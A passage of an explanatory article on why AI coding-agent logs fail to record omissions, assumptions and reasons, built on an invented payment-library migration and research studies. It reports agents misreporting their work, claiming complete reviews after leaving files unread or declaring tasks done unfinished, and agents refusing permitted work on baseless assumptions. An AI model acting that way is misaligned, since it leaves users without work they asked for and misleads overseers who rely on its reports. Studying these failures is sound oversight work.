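# What logs of an AI agent's actions cannot record: omissions, assumptions and reasons

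## What does a log of an agent's work contain, and what is said to be missing from it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools to read files, edit them and run commands, and then working from the results. Ordinary software around the model executes these calls and saves a record of them, called a log, so a person can see what the agent did. A common complaint is that the log doesn't show what the agent skipped, what it assumed or why it made its choices, all of which the person may need to know.

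The complaint matters in practice because of how people now use agents, especially in programming. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes how a developer typically hands over a task, steps away and comes back to a message about the work. The developer reads the message, perhaps glances at the changed lines, and moves on. GitHub's Copilot agent similarly finishes the task and then requests a review from the person who delegated it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for approval before each edit or command, but in recent versions interactive sessions don't start in that mode. Instead, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

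A person supervising an agent may see none of the steps as they happen, and has to judge a long piece of work from a summary and a list of changed lines. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, point out that supervisors use such reports to decide whether to intervene at all, and that nobody investigates a failure they never heard of. Reading the changed lines is a good way to catch some mistakes. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, describe a developer who reviewed an agent's edits, noticed that it had wrongly altered a function call, and rejected that one edit. The developer could see that mistake on the screen, but the changed lines would not have shown a file that the agent should have changed and never opened.

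### How an agent works through a harness

Engineers call the software around the model a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word to the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart and so put its power to use. It defines a harness as software that runs a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; gives the model tools; manages the text in the model's context; and applies some control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model following instructions. *Harness Engineering* (2026) counts the harness as part of the agent, which it defines as a model plus a harness. For questions about records, it is more convenient to separate the two and use "agent" for the model at work, because the model writes some of the text that a session leaves behind and the harness collects the rest.

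Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the loop step by step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
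4. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user. Bolin's sample of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

In this loop, the harness already needs the earlier calls and outputs for the next prompt, so saving a record of them takes little extra work. In Codex, one entry holds the tool's name, the exact command and an identifier, and another entry with the same identifier holds the output. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. It also copies each file before editing it, so that the user can restore the earlier version.

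The **full record** of a session has three parts. The **mechanical log** is the part that the harness produces without the model composing it. It contains the tool calls, their outputs, and the diffs, which list line by line what the agent added to and removed from files. A **reasoning trace** is the text a model produces while working out what to do, before or between its actions. A **narrative** is any account of the work that the agent writes itself, such as the closing message or the note attached to a saved change.

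Products mix these kinds of record. GitHub's "session log" page shows both Copilot's tool use and its internal reasoning. Codex puts the reasoning in the same list as the tool calls, as a short summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt. The mechanical log also contains borderline cases. Codex's tool for updating a plan has a field for an explanation, and when an agent saves its changes with a descriptive note, the note is part of a command. The harness records both accurately, but they count as narrative because the model wrote the words. A comment that the agent puts in the code is a similar case.

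### An invented example

In this invented example, a company runs three services named billing, orders and reports. All three use version 3 of a payment library, packaged as paylib3. Version 4 is a separate package, paylib4. Its main function has a new name, and every amount must be a whole number of cents.

The **request** is what the user asked for, including any limits. Here, the user asked the agent to move billing, orders and reports from version 3 to version 4 of the payment library, keep the public interface (the functions that other programs call) unchanged, update the tests, and add an entry to the changelog (the file that lists changes for the project's users).

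The agent works for a few minutes, and the harness saves ten tool calls. They appear here in shortened form, with the output after the arrow:

```
01  list   services/                         -> billing  orders  reports
02  read   services/billing/charge.py        -> 58 lines
03  read   services/orders/checkout.py       -> 91 lines
04  write  shared/pay_adapter.py             -> created, 4 lines
05  edit   services/billing/charge.py        -> 1 line changed
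06  edit   services/billing/test_charge.py   -> 3 lines changed
07  run    pytest services/billing           -> 14 passed
08  edit   services/orders/checkout.py       -> 1 line changed
09  edit   services/orders/test_checkout.py  -> 2 lines changed
10  run    pytest services/orders            -> 22 passed
```

Part of the diff looks like this:

```
--- /dev/null
+++ b/shared/pay_adapter.py
@@ -0,0 +1,4 @@
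+import paylib4
+
+def charge(customer, amount):
+    return paylib4.create_payment(customer=customer, amount=amount)
--- a/services/billing/charge.py
+++ b/services/billing/charge.py
@@ -1,3 +1,3 @@
 import logging
-from paylib3 import charge
+from shared.pay_adapter import charge
 from billing.models import Invoice
```

The manual for GNU's diff program explains how to read the format. Two header lines name the old and the new file. If /dev/null appears in place of the old file's name, there was no old file. Next, a line marked with @ signs gives the position of the change. In the lines that follow, a plus sign marks an added line, a minus sign a removed line, and a space a line that both versions share.

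The new file is an adapter, a small function that keeps the old name and arguments and passes each call to version 4. The agent therefore had to change only one line in billing's code and one in orders, the lines that import the function. The callers, which are the places in the code that call the function, stayed the same.

The agent then ends the session with a message, which is the narrative: "I moved the services to version 4 of the payment library, using a small adapter, and updated the tests. All tests pass." The model selected what to mention in this message, but not what to record in the log, which the harness made by copying down calls and outputs, or in the diff, which a program made by comparing files. "All tests pass" is true of the 36 tests that ran, and "the services" doesn't specify which services were moved.

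### Omission, assumption and rationale

An **omission** is something the request called for that the agent did not do. In the example, the reports service still runs on version 3, and the changelog has no new entry. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use the word in a second sense, for actions that an agent took but left out of its report. In that case, the work itself may be complete.

An **assumption** is something the result depends on that the agent treated as true without checking. The agent passed the amounts on unchanged, which is correct only if billing and orders already store them in cents. If they store dollars, a customer who owes 50 dollars will pay 50 cents. The tests do not catch this because they replace the payment library with a stand-in that accepts any number.

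The definition is close to one that software engineers used before there were agents. *Automatic Identification and Extraction of Assumptions on GitHub* (2023) describes an assumption as something uncertain that people accept as true. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) defines an implicit assumption in model-written code more precisely, as a proposition that meets three conditions: the prompt does not state it; the code behaves as if it were true; and some alternative would also satisfy the prompt but lead to different behavior on at least one permitted input. The assumption about cents meets these conditions. Wu's definition is wider, though, because it also covers many things that are closer to free choices than to beliefs, such as whether a function that finds two numbers with a given sum returns the numbers or their positions in the list.

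A **rationale** is the set of reasons for a choice, including the options considered and rejected. Here it would explain why the agent wrote an adapter instead of changing the callers to use version 4 directly. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy that splits the reasons for a code change into 15 components, including the goal of the change, the need behind it, the constraints on it and the alternatives. In the paper's opening example, from the networking library OkHttp, the goal and the need are recorded in different places. The note on one change gives the goal, which was to drop support for a certain protocol extension. The need, a bug in Android 4.4 that could crash programs, appears only in a code comment and old discussion threads.

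These categories can overlap. If the agent had left the reports service alone because it assumed the service was retired, that assumption would be the reason for the omission, and a user who learned of the omission would still want to know about the assumption.

### The weak and the strong form of the claim

*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) argues that a commit, the unit in which programmers save a set of changes to a project's history, keeps the final diff but loses the constraints, the rejected alternatives and the known weaknesses. It calls this lost material the "Decision Shadow". *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower point about git, the most common tool for keeping such histories. Git can identify the commit that last changed any given line, but it doesn't link the line to the failure that prompted the change. Similar complaints were made before AI agents existed,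 and design-rationale research grew up around the same gap in the work of human engineers.

GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each of the agent's commits would link to the session logs, "so you can understand why Copilot made a change". This conflicts with Stetsenko's view less than it appears to, because Stetsenko has the diff in mind and GitHub's logs include the model's reasoning. Whether "the log" contains the reasons therefore depends on which record is meant. Xu and colleagues distinguish between the agent's reports, the terminal output, and the full recorded context. Success with the full context would not show that the mechanical log is enough.

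Even with the mechanical log fixed as the subject, the claim comes in two strengths.

The weak form of the claim is that the log contains no explicit statement of what the agent omitted, what it assumed or why it acted as it did. In the example, no line reads "skipped reports", "took amounts to be in cents" or "chose an adapter because". One can test this by checking what kinds of entry a harness saves and reading some logs. The claim is nearly true by construction, because the entries are calls, outputs and diffs. When an explanation does appear among them, the model usually wrote it.

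According to the strong form, even a careful reader who also has the request cannot work these things out from the log. That is a claim about inference, so examining the file format cannot settle it. Many facts are easy to infer from a log even though no line contains them. In the example, no line gives the total number of tests that ran, but a reader can find it by adding 14 and 22.

One way to support the strong form is to find two different histories that would leave the same log. For example, the agent might have written the adapter because the user wanted the public interface unchanged, or because an adapter meant fewer edits. If both reasons would have produced the same ten calls and the same diff, no reader can tell from those alone which reason the agent had. A reader who knows how programmers or agents usually behave might still guess right more often than not, and whether a good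 guess is enough depends on what the reader wants it for.

The other way to test the claim is to give people or models the log and the request, ask them what the agent skipped, assumed and intended, and compare their answers with the truth. A reader who reliably succeeds refutes the strong form of the claim for that kind of question, but a failure proves less because a better reader might succeed. The truth is also much easier to establish for some questions than for others. Anyone can open the reports service and see which version it imports, but the only evidence of the reason for the adapter may be the agent's own account. Agents' reports mention few of the actions the agents took, so they may not be a good guide to the reasons either.

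## Why does a log not show what was skipped, and when can it?

A harness saves events, and when an agent leaves something out, there is no event to save. In the payment library example, the agent left the reports service on version 3 and never opened the changelog. Even a much more detailed log of that session would have no line for either omission.

Clarke (2012) argues in *Absence of action* that in many cases nothing in the world is the omission, and there is only an action that did not take place. He reasons that an omission usually isn't whatever the person did instead, because the two have different properties. If Al forgets a planned walk with Tom and goes jogging with Sue, his jogging may be fast, but his not walking with Tom isn't.

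During its session, the agent also didn't rename the billing service or translate the code comments into French, and the log lacks entries for these just as it lacks one for the changelog. Clarke doesn't count every absence of action as an omission. Nelkin and Rickless, reviewing Clarke's later book *Omissions* (2014), give the condition that some "norm, standard, or ideal" must call for the action. A promise to buy milk is enough. Norms also let us count omissions. Someone who forgets both the milk and the dry cleaning has omitted two things because they were supposed to do both.

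For an agent, the main norm is the request. Nelkin and Rickless point out that the condition is vague in some cases, since Clarke leaves open whether a departure from mere habit counts as an omission. Requests can be vague too. If the user had not mentioned the changelog, but the team had always updated it with every change, people could reasonably disagree about whether the agent omitted anything.

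### Subtracting the log from the request

Let R be the set of items that the request calls for, and D the set of items that the log shows as done. The omissions are the items that are in R but not in D:

omissions = R − D

In the example, a reader might divide the request into six items and look for each of them in the log:

- Billing on version 4: entries 04 and 05 create the adapter and make billing import it.
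- Orders on version 4: entries 04 and 08 do the same for orders.
- Reports on version 4: nothing.
- Public interface unchanged: no entry could show this being done, because it is a limit. The reader has to check that the diff leaves the public functions alone.
- Tests updated: entries 06 and 09.
- Changelog entry added: nothing.

If the diff passes the interface check, D contains four of the six items in R, and the two missing items are the reports on version 4 and the changelog entry.

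The reader had to supply two things to get this result. One is the division of the request into items, which can change the result even though the log stays the same. If each service's tests are a separate item, R has eight items and there are three omissions, because the agent didn't update the tests for reports either. If "move the services" is a single item, R has four items, and the reader must decide whether moving two of the three services is enough. If the reader decides it is, the reports service no longer counts as an omission and only the changelog remains.

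The reader also had to judge whether an item was done. Entry 06 shows that three lines changed in a test file, but whether the tests are now "updated" depends on what the user wanted them to check. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that had to fix a slow connection in a telecom support benchmark. The agent called the function that declares the task done when the measured speed was 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. A log can contain both the measurement and the call, but a reader who doesn't know the requirement still can't tell that the work is unfinished. Wang and colleagues determined a task's actual progress by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and reading its state.

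Many failures fall somewhere between done and not done. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) examined 1,000 requirements, from 50 software projects, that agents had failed to implement. It sorted them into four groups: the feature was absent, it was only partly there, its logic was wrong, or it failed because of a fault in another part of the system (15.3% of the failures). Only an absent feature is likely to leave a clear gap in the log. In the other cases the agent may well have edited the right files, and a reader who counts edits will mistake the requirement for done.

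*SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026), which tests agents on mobile app development, found that in 4–7% of tasks on average, they made a change in one place and missed other files that needed it. In one task, the agent had to extend a sharing feature in at least five situations. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.5, changed one file and covered one situation. In a log, this would look like a successful edit, but the benchmark's test caught the omission because someone had written the minimum of five into it beforehand.

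A reader can also wrongly conclude that the agent skipped a step. If one of the agent's commands had run a script that wrote the changelog entry, the tool calls alone might not show it. The reader would have to check the diff or the changelog.

### How auditors look for missing entries

Auditors have long had to look for what is missing from a record, and they treat this as separate from checking what is there. The current US standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, distinguishes several claims that a company implicitly makes when it publishes its accounts. One is "existence or occurrence", which for transactions means that the recorded ones took place. Another is "completeness", which means that the accounts include everything they should.

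The two checks run in opposite directions, as a student guide from ACCA, an accountancy body, illustrates with sales. To test occurrence, the auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and traces each one back to an invoice, a dispatch note and a customer's order. To test completeness, the auditor picks customers' orders and traces them forward to the ledger. Tracing backward cannot reveal a missing sale, because every item in the sample comes from the ledger. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, likewise has the auditor test completeness by selecting from items expected to be in the accounts.

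A reader of the agent's log can make the same mistake. Entry 05 records a changed line in billing's code, which the reader can confirm by opening the file. All ten entries would pass this check, but the reader still wouldn't know that the changelog lacks an entry. Someone who starts from the request and opens the changelog would see the omission immediately.

The parallel isn't exact, because an auditor usually worries about a sale that took place but never reached the ledger, whereas the agent's log may record everything the agent did even though the work is incomplete. Tracing forward reveals both problems. If the company never shipped an order, the ledger rightly has no entry for it, but an auditor who starts from the order will notice that it wasn't shipped.

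A monitoring review by ACCA lists auditors who checked recorded debts to suppliers against invoices when they should have looked for debts that nobody had recorded. It suggests using sources other than the ledger, such as payments and invoices from after the year's end. Where a bank's confirmation letter is not available, it suggests watching the client log in to online banking, in case there are accounts the auditor doesn't know about.

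Auditors also cannot confirm that records are complete just by asking management. The PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Completeness Assertion* contains a 1986 interpretation of the US standards, since withdrawn, under which a written statement from management that nothing was missing was not sufficient evidence, even together with the auditor's own assessment of the company's controls. An agent's message that it has finished everything is the same kind of evidence.

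### When the full set of items is known

When R is a list that anyone can write down in advance, such as the files in a folder, and the test for "done" is simple, a program can do the subtraction. The example comes close to this. Entry 01 lists the services as billing, orders and reports, but the later entries contain paths for billing and orders only, so a few lines of code could flag reports from the log alone. The same code could not flag the changelog, because the word appears nowhere in the log.

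*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a large scale. The researchers gave agents five review tasks: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files), a check of mathematical proofs (240 files), and a plan for a software team's next stretch of work (519 documents). Each agent had to deliver a one-page brief and explain how it had scoped its review. The researchers hid one to four defects in each set of files. They also made sure every set fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of each proprietary model, so those models could not have skipped files for lack of room.

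They tested twelve models. The eight proprietary ones (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each ran in their maker's own command-line harness. The four with downloadable weights (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash) ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

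A program then searched the saved tool outputs and counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file had reached the agent. This rule is generous because a single line from a search result is enough. For runs that left files untouched, another language model read the agent's final report and the list of those files, then judged whether the report disclosed the gap. The researchers repeated this judgment eight times for each run, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs.

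| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Left files untouched and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full.

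In one run of the security audit, GPT-5.6-terra opened 75 of the 100 files. Its report contained no plain falsehood. It described a "static, source-level review" covering every registered route (a web address that the service responds to), along with authentication, data handling and other areas. It didn't claim to have read every file, and it didn't mention the 25 it had never opened, most of which were in the code that does the service's internal work. A user with only the report would have no reason to ask about them, but a program can identify all 25 by comparing the log with a list of the files in the folder.

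Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to hand parts of the work to subagents, which are additional copies of a model directed by the main agent. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

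These rates don't carry over to short requests. Smyth and colleagues chose large, tangled sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. Larger sets also give an agent more chances to miss a file. An agent that skipped each file independently with a probability of 1% would leave at least one of 100 files unopened in 63% of runs. Whether an unopened file is an omission still depends on what the request called for. Someone who asks for a one-page brief may be content with a selective search, as long as the report describes it as selective.

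The subtraction also requires a complete log. Several of the harnesses store subagents' activity in separate records, which the researchers had to collect before counting. Otherwise, a file that only a subagent had read would have looked unopened.

Even a complete log is better evidence that an agent skipped a file than that it reviewed one. An agent's report mentioned a defect 83.2% of the time when the agent had received all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time when some or all of those lines were missing. In the audit by GPT-5.6-terra, the agent read all four files with planted defects in full but reported only two of the defects, so the 25 files it left unopened do not explain the two it missed.

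Smyth and colleagues examined this more closely in the proof task by giving a model only the file with the faulty proof. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without marking the change, and then found nothing wrong. The log of such a run correctly shows that the agent read the file. Commands that process many files at once can mislead a reader in a similar way. In one review of the payments service, the agent reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had done so, but compiling a file doesn't show its text to the model, and the text of 85 files never reached it.

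### Why the agent left something out

Suppose the user knows from the comparison that the reports service is still on version 3. The agent may have left it there for any of several reasons, and the user's best next step depends on which.

| Reason | What could have happened | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | The agent lost track of reports after it finished orders | Ask it to finish, and check the other items as well |
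| Postponed | The agent meant to leave reports for a later session | Decide when, and note the task somewhere that outlasts the session |
| Blocked | The agent had no permission to edit that folder | Grant the permission or give the job to someone who has it |
| Refused | The agent took the change to be forbidden | Correct the misunderstanding or change the request |
| Judged unnecessary | The agent believed that the company had retired the service | Find out whether that is true and, if so, leave the service alone |

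A wrong guess about why the agent skipped a step can waste time or money. If the agent lacked a permission, telling it to try again will produce the same failure. If it skipped an update on purpose and the user assumes it forgot, the user may pay to update a service that nobody uses.

The ten entries in the example fit almost every row of the table. Some reasons tend to leave traces. An agent that tries to edit a protected folder usually gets an error message, which the harness saves. But an agent that has read in its instructions that the folder is off limits may never try, so there is no error to save. A refusal is easy to see when it covers the whole task, as with Gemini and the three code reviews. But if an agent refuses one item out of six and doesn't mention it, the log looks the same as if the agent had forgotten it.

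*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) traced omitted steps to their causes in simulated tasks. In some cases, the agent declined in words and made no attempt. In others, it tried but wrote the wrong code or work-order number, or the control software wrongly blocked an open step. The researchers could separate these causes because they had generated the tasks and knew which steps were open, and because the control software issued an explicit verdict on each step. Users don't normally have that knowledge or those verdicts for their own projects.

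Even when the user knows that an omission was deliberate, the agent's reason may be bad. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists two such failures. In one, the agent rejects a request it could have carried out because it wrongly assumes, without any basis, that the request is not allowed. In the other, the user asks for an action only if some condition holds, and the agent gives up although it could have checked the condition. If the user had asked for the reports service to be moved only if it was still in use, an agent that skipped it without checking would leave the same log as one that already knew the service was retired.

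Clarke draws some of the same distinctions. As Nelkin and Rickless explain, Clarke separates intentional omissions, or refrainings, from cases like the forgotten milk. Clarke also argues that someone who forgets to go to the store, but could not have gone anyway because the car battery was dead, failed to go but did not omit to go. A blocked item might not be an omission by that standard, but it makes sense to count it as one here because the user still has a service on the old version. The distinction mainly helps in deciding whether to fix the agent or its surroundings.

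Kaisa Kärki, in a study of people's intentional omissions, argues that an outside observer can easily confuse them with passivity, so researchers should listen to the people themselves. The user of an agent is in the same position as the observer. The log and the request together can show that the agent left out the reports service, but not whether it forgot the service or decided against it. A note such as "left reports alone because its settings file marks it as retired" would point to one row of the table, and the user could check the settings file.

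## Why does a log not show what the agent assumed?

An assumption, like an omission, leaves no event for the harness to save. A reader can look for omissions by checking each item in the request against the log, but can't look for assumptions this way because neither the request nor the log lists what the agent might have taken for granted.

In the payment library example, version 4 expects whole cents, and the agent's adapter passes every amount on unchanged. At least three different agents could have written it:

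- One agent opened the data models for billing and orders, saw that both store whole cents, and concluded that it didn't need to convert anything.
- Another wondered about the unit, guessed that it was cents, and carried on.
- Another never thought about units, and passed the amount on because the old function had an argument with the same name.

The agent that checked whether the services store cents, the agent that guessed, and the agent that never considered the question all produce the same diff. The first made no assumption, and its log has extra entries for the files it opened. The other two can leave identical logs, so only a reasoning trace or a narrative could distinguish them. If the services do store cents, the adapter works in all three cases, so testing it won't reveal which agent wrote it.

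*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) says that an implementation choice meets a requirement *under premises P* if the resulting behavior satisfies the requirement given P. The premises can come from the task description or be the agent's own conclusions. Here, the requirement is to charge customers what they owe, and the choice is to pass the amount on unchanged. The request and the diff show both, but not the premise. The reader can't infer the premise from them, because more than one would make the choice meet the requirement. The agent may have believed that the services store cents, or that version 4 converts dollars by itself.

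### Which assumptions could a narrative report?

An agent can report an assumption it noticed making. The agent that guessed could have ended its message with "I took the amounts to be in cents; please confirm", and the user could have confirmed or corrected the unit in a minute.

An agent cannot report an assumption it made without noticing. If someone asks it afterward which unit the services use, it might see the problem, but it would be investigating again rather than describing its original work.

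It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model noticed an ambiguity and didn't mention it, or never noticed it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of the time. But the models nearly always answered when they were simply given the questions. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that the models know about the ambiguity but don't show it. However, a model that can find an ambiguity when asked to look for one may not notice it when asked to answer the question. Many of the models also labeled clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their success came from a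 general tendency to say "ambiguous". The models were also old, from the generations of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

Other assumptions come from the request. The user who asked for all three services to move to version 4 assumed that the company still needed all three. If one has been retired, an agent that moves it has still done what the user asked, and its log will look like a success.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 60 deliberately vague programming requests, ten of which contained a false premise. In one task, the user of a charitable-giving app asked the agent to let people split a donation across several organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure for this, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and the agent had come across the code that did it. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed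 52.2% of its attempts at the benchmark, but that score covers many kinds of mistakes, so it doesn't show how often agents accept a false premise.

An agent can report an assumption that the user made only if it notices it. A saved copy of the request helps because it preserves the user's own words. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, recommends that scientists publish their full conversations with agents, partly so that later researchers can search the prompts for misconceptions. Without the request, the user's assumptions are harder to identify. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out that once the code exists, it is difficult to tell which assumptions came from the developer.

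### Evidence that the agent did not check

A log can be good evidence about an assumption the reader already has in mind. Suppose the user wonders whether the agent checked the unit. It could have opened the data models, looked at a stored invoice, read the manual for version 3, or made a trial payment. None of the log's ten entries records any of these steps. The user would still need to check the full output of entries 02 and 03, since one of those files might contain a comment about cents, and any standing instructions the agent received. If those don't mention the unit either, the user can be fairly confident that the agent never established it during the session.

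An entry that looks like a check is weaker evidence. For example, the 36 passing tests never reached the real payment library, so they are no evidence about the unit.

To get a full list of assumptions this way, a reader would need another subtraction:

assumptions = (what the result depends on) − (what the agent checked)

The log helps identify what the agent didn't check, but it doesn't list everything the result depends on, and that list would be endless. The adapter works only if version 4 accepts payments of 1,000 dollars, 1,001 dollars, and so on. It also works only if the customer argument means the same thing in both versions, the live servers have version 4 installed, and version 4 doesn't charge a customer twice when the network fails. The agent checked none of these. It also didn't check the company's postal address, but the result doesn't depend on that.

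The reader has to know what could go wrong to pick out the few possible assumptions that deserve attention. A developer who knows that version 4 counts in cents will ask about units immediately, but without that knowledge they could read the whole log and find nothing suspicious.

### The Ariane 501 failure

Human engineers lose track of assumptions too. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket lost its guidance data 30 seconds after lift-off, veered off course and broke up. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the guidance computer shut down because a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the software to convert into an integer. The backup computer ran the same software and had failed in the same way a twentieth of a second earlier.

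The software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. Its designers had looked for conversions that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload to 80% of its capacity, and reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or far below the danger level. For the variable that caused the failure, this was true on Ariane 4 because of the rocket's path in its first 40 seconds of flight, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The code that failed aligns the guidance system before launch. It had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the project let it keep running for about 40 seconds, as on Ariane 4, so that the two rockets would have the same system.

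Anyone who read the code could see that four variables had protection and three did not, but not whether somebody had decided this or overlooked the three. The Inquiry Board found no reference to a justification in the code. The project partners had made the decision jointly, but there was so much documentation that the assumption behind it was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave the flight path of Ariane 5 out of the specification for the guidance system, so a reviewer who found the assumption could not have checked it against the specification.

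The Ariane 5 project thus inherited the software along with an assumption that the original designers had considered. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, calls for identifying all the implicit assumptions that the code and its justification documents make about values supplied by the equipment. It also asks engineers to give justification documents "the same attention as code".

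The Board found that testing the guidance system on the ground with simulated data from an Ariane 5 flight would also have exposed the error, even if nobody had thought of the assumption. The equivalent for the payment adapter would be to make a trial payment through the real version 4 and compare the charge with the invoice. Such tests can catch errors only in the situations that somebody decides to test.

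### Research on assumptions in software design

In *Architectural Mismatch* (1995), Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom describe trying to build a system from four existing pieces of software. They expected it to take six months and one person-year of work, but it took two years and nearly five person-years. The pieces were built on conflicting assumptions about the rest of the system. For example, three of them were each written to run the program's main loop.

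In *Explicit Assumptions Enrich Architectural Models* (2005), Lago and van Vliet observed that designers often plan for what may change, and proposed that they also write down what they expect to stay the same. In *Recovering Architectural Assumptions* (2006), Roeller, Lago and van Vliet developed a method for finding the undocumented assumptions in an existing product, using interviews as well as code and documents. Yang, Liang and Avgeriou published a systematic survey of work on the subject in 2018.

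### How often do agents ask, and what happens when they guess?

In recent experiments, researchers removed some of the information from clear tasks and watched what agents did. This avoids the problem of the endless list, because the researchers know what is missing and so what the agent has to ask about or assume.

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) used 51 tasks in which an agent had to predict one column of a table. They gave the correct column a meaningless name such as "val_1" and added a decoy called "val_2", which had the same spread of values and, in most tasks, was about as easy to predict. They told the agent only to predict the "value". Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the decoy in 39–63% of runs. Their code ran and their submissions were valid. At most 4% of runs ended with a final answer that flagged the ambiguity in a way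 the user could act on, even though the models acknowledged it in some of their reasoning traces.

When the agents could ask one question before they started modeling, they chose the decoy in only 2–24% of runs. The answers were always prompt and true, which real users can't guarantee. Knowing when to ask was harder. With a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the ambiguous tasks and on none of the clear ones. But under the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked in a separate set of tasks that didn't say how the predictions would be scored.

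Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted 1,131 gaps in 300 tasks. Half the tasks involved programming and half involved writing SQL database queries. One query, for example, had to count "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but the task did not specify how short a quick stop was. The agents had a tool for asking a simulated person questions. Ordinary benchmarks give a lucky guess the same score as a careful question, so the researchers chose gaps that an agent was unlikely to guess correctly. The table shows how many tasks each model solved within three attempts.

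| Model | SQL, all information given | SQL, agent had to ask | Programming, all information given | Programming, agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The agents failed for different reasons. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and acted confidently on wrong beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 often did detect it. In 45% of the failures the researchers classified under "alignment", it recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. A mechanical log would contain every question an agent asked, but if the agent asked nothing about a gap, the log would not show whether it had noticed the gap.

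Users could not have prevented all of this by rereading their requests. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the gaps in the SQL tasks by asking questions when it had only the text of the tasks, and 61% when it could also explore the database. Many of the gaps became apparent only after the work began.

Agents also miss gaps that are visible from the start. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replaced 500 detailed bug reports and feature requests with vague summaries. When the instructions only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none for 44% of the vague versions. When the instructions described questions as critical to success, that share fell to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, whatever the wording. Both models are from 2025.

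For newer models, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much the missing information matters. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A second model played the client. Two of the models did every task under three conditions:

| Model | No contact with the client | Could question the client first | Full requirements given |
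|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

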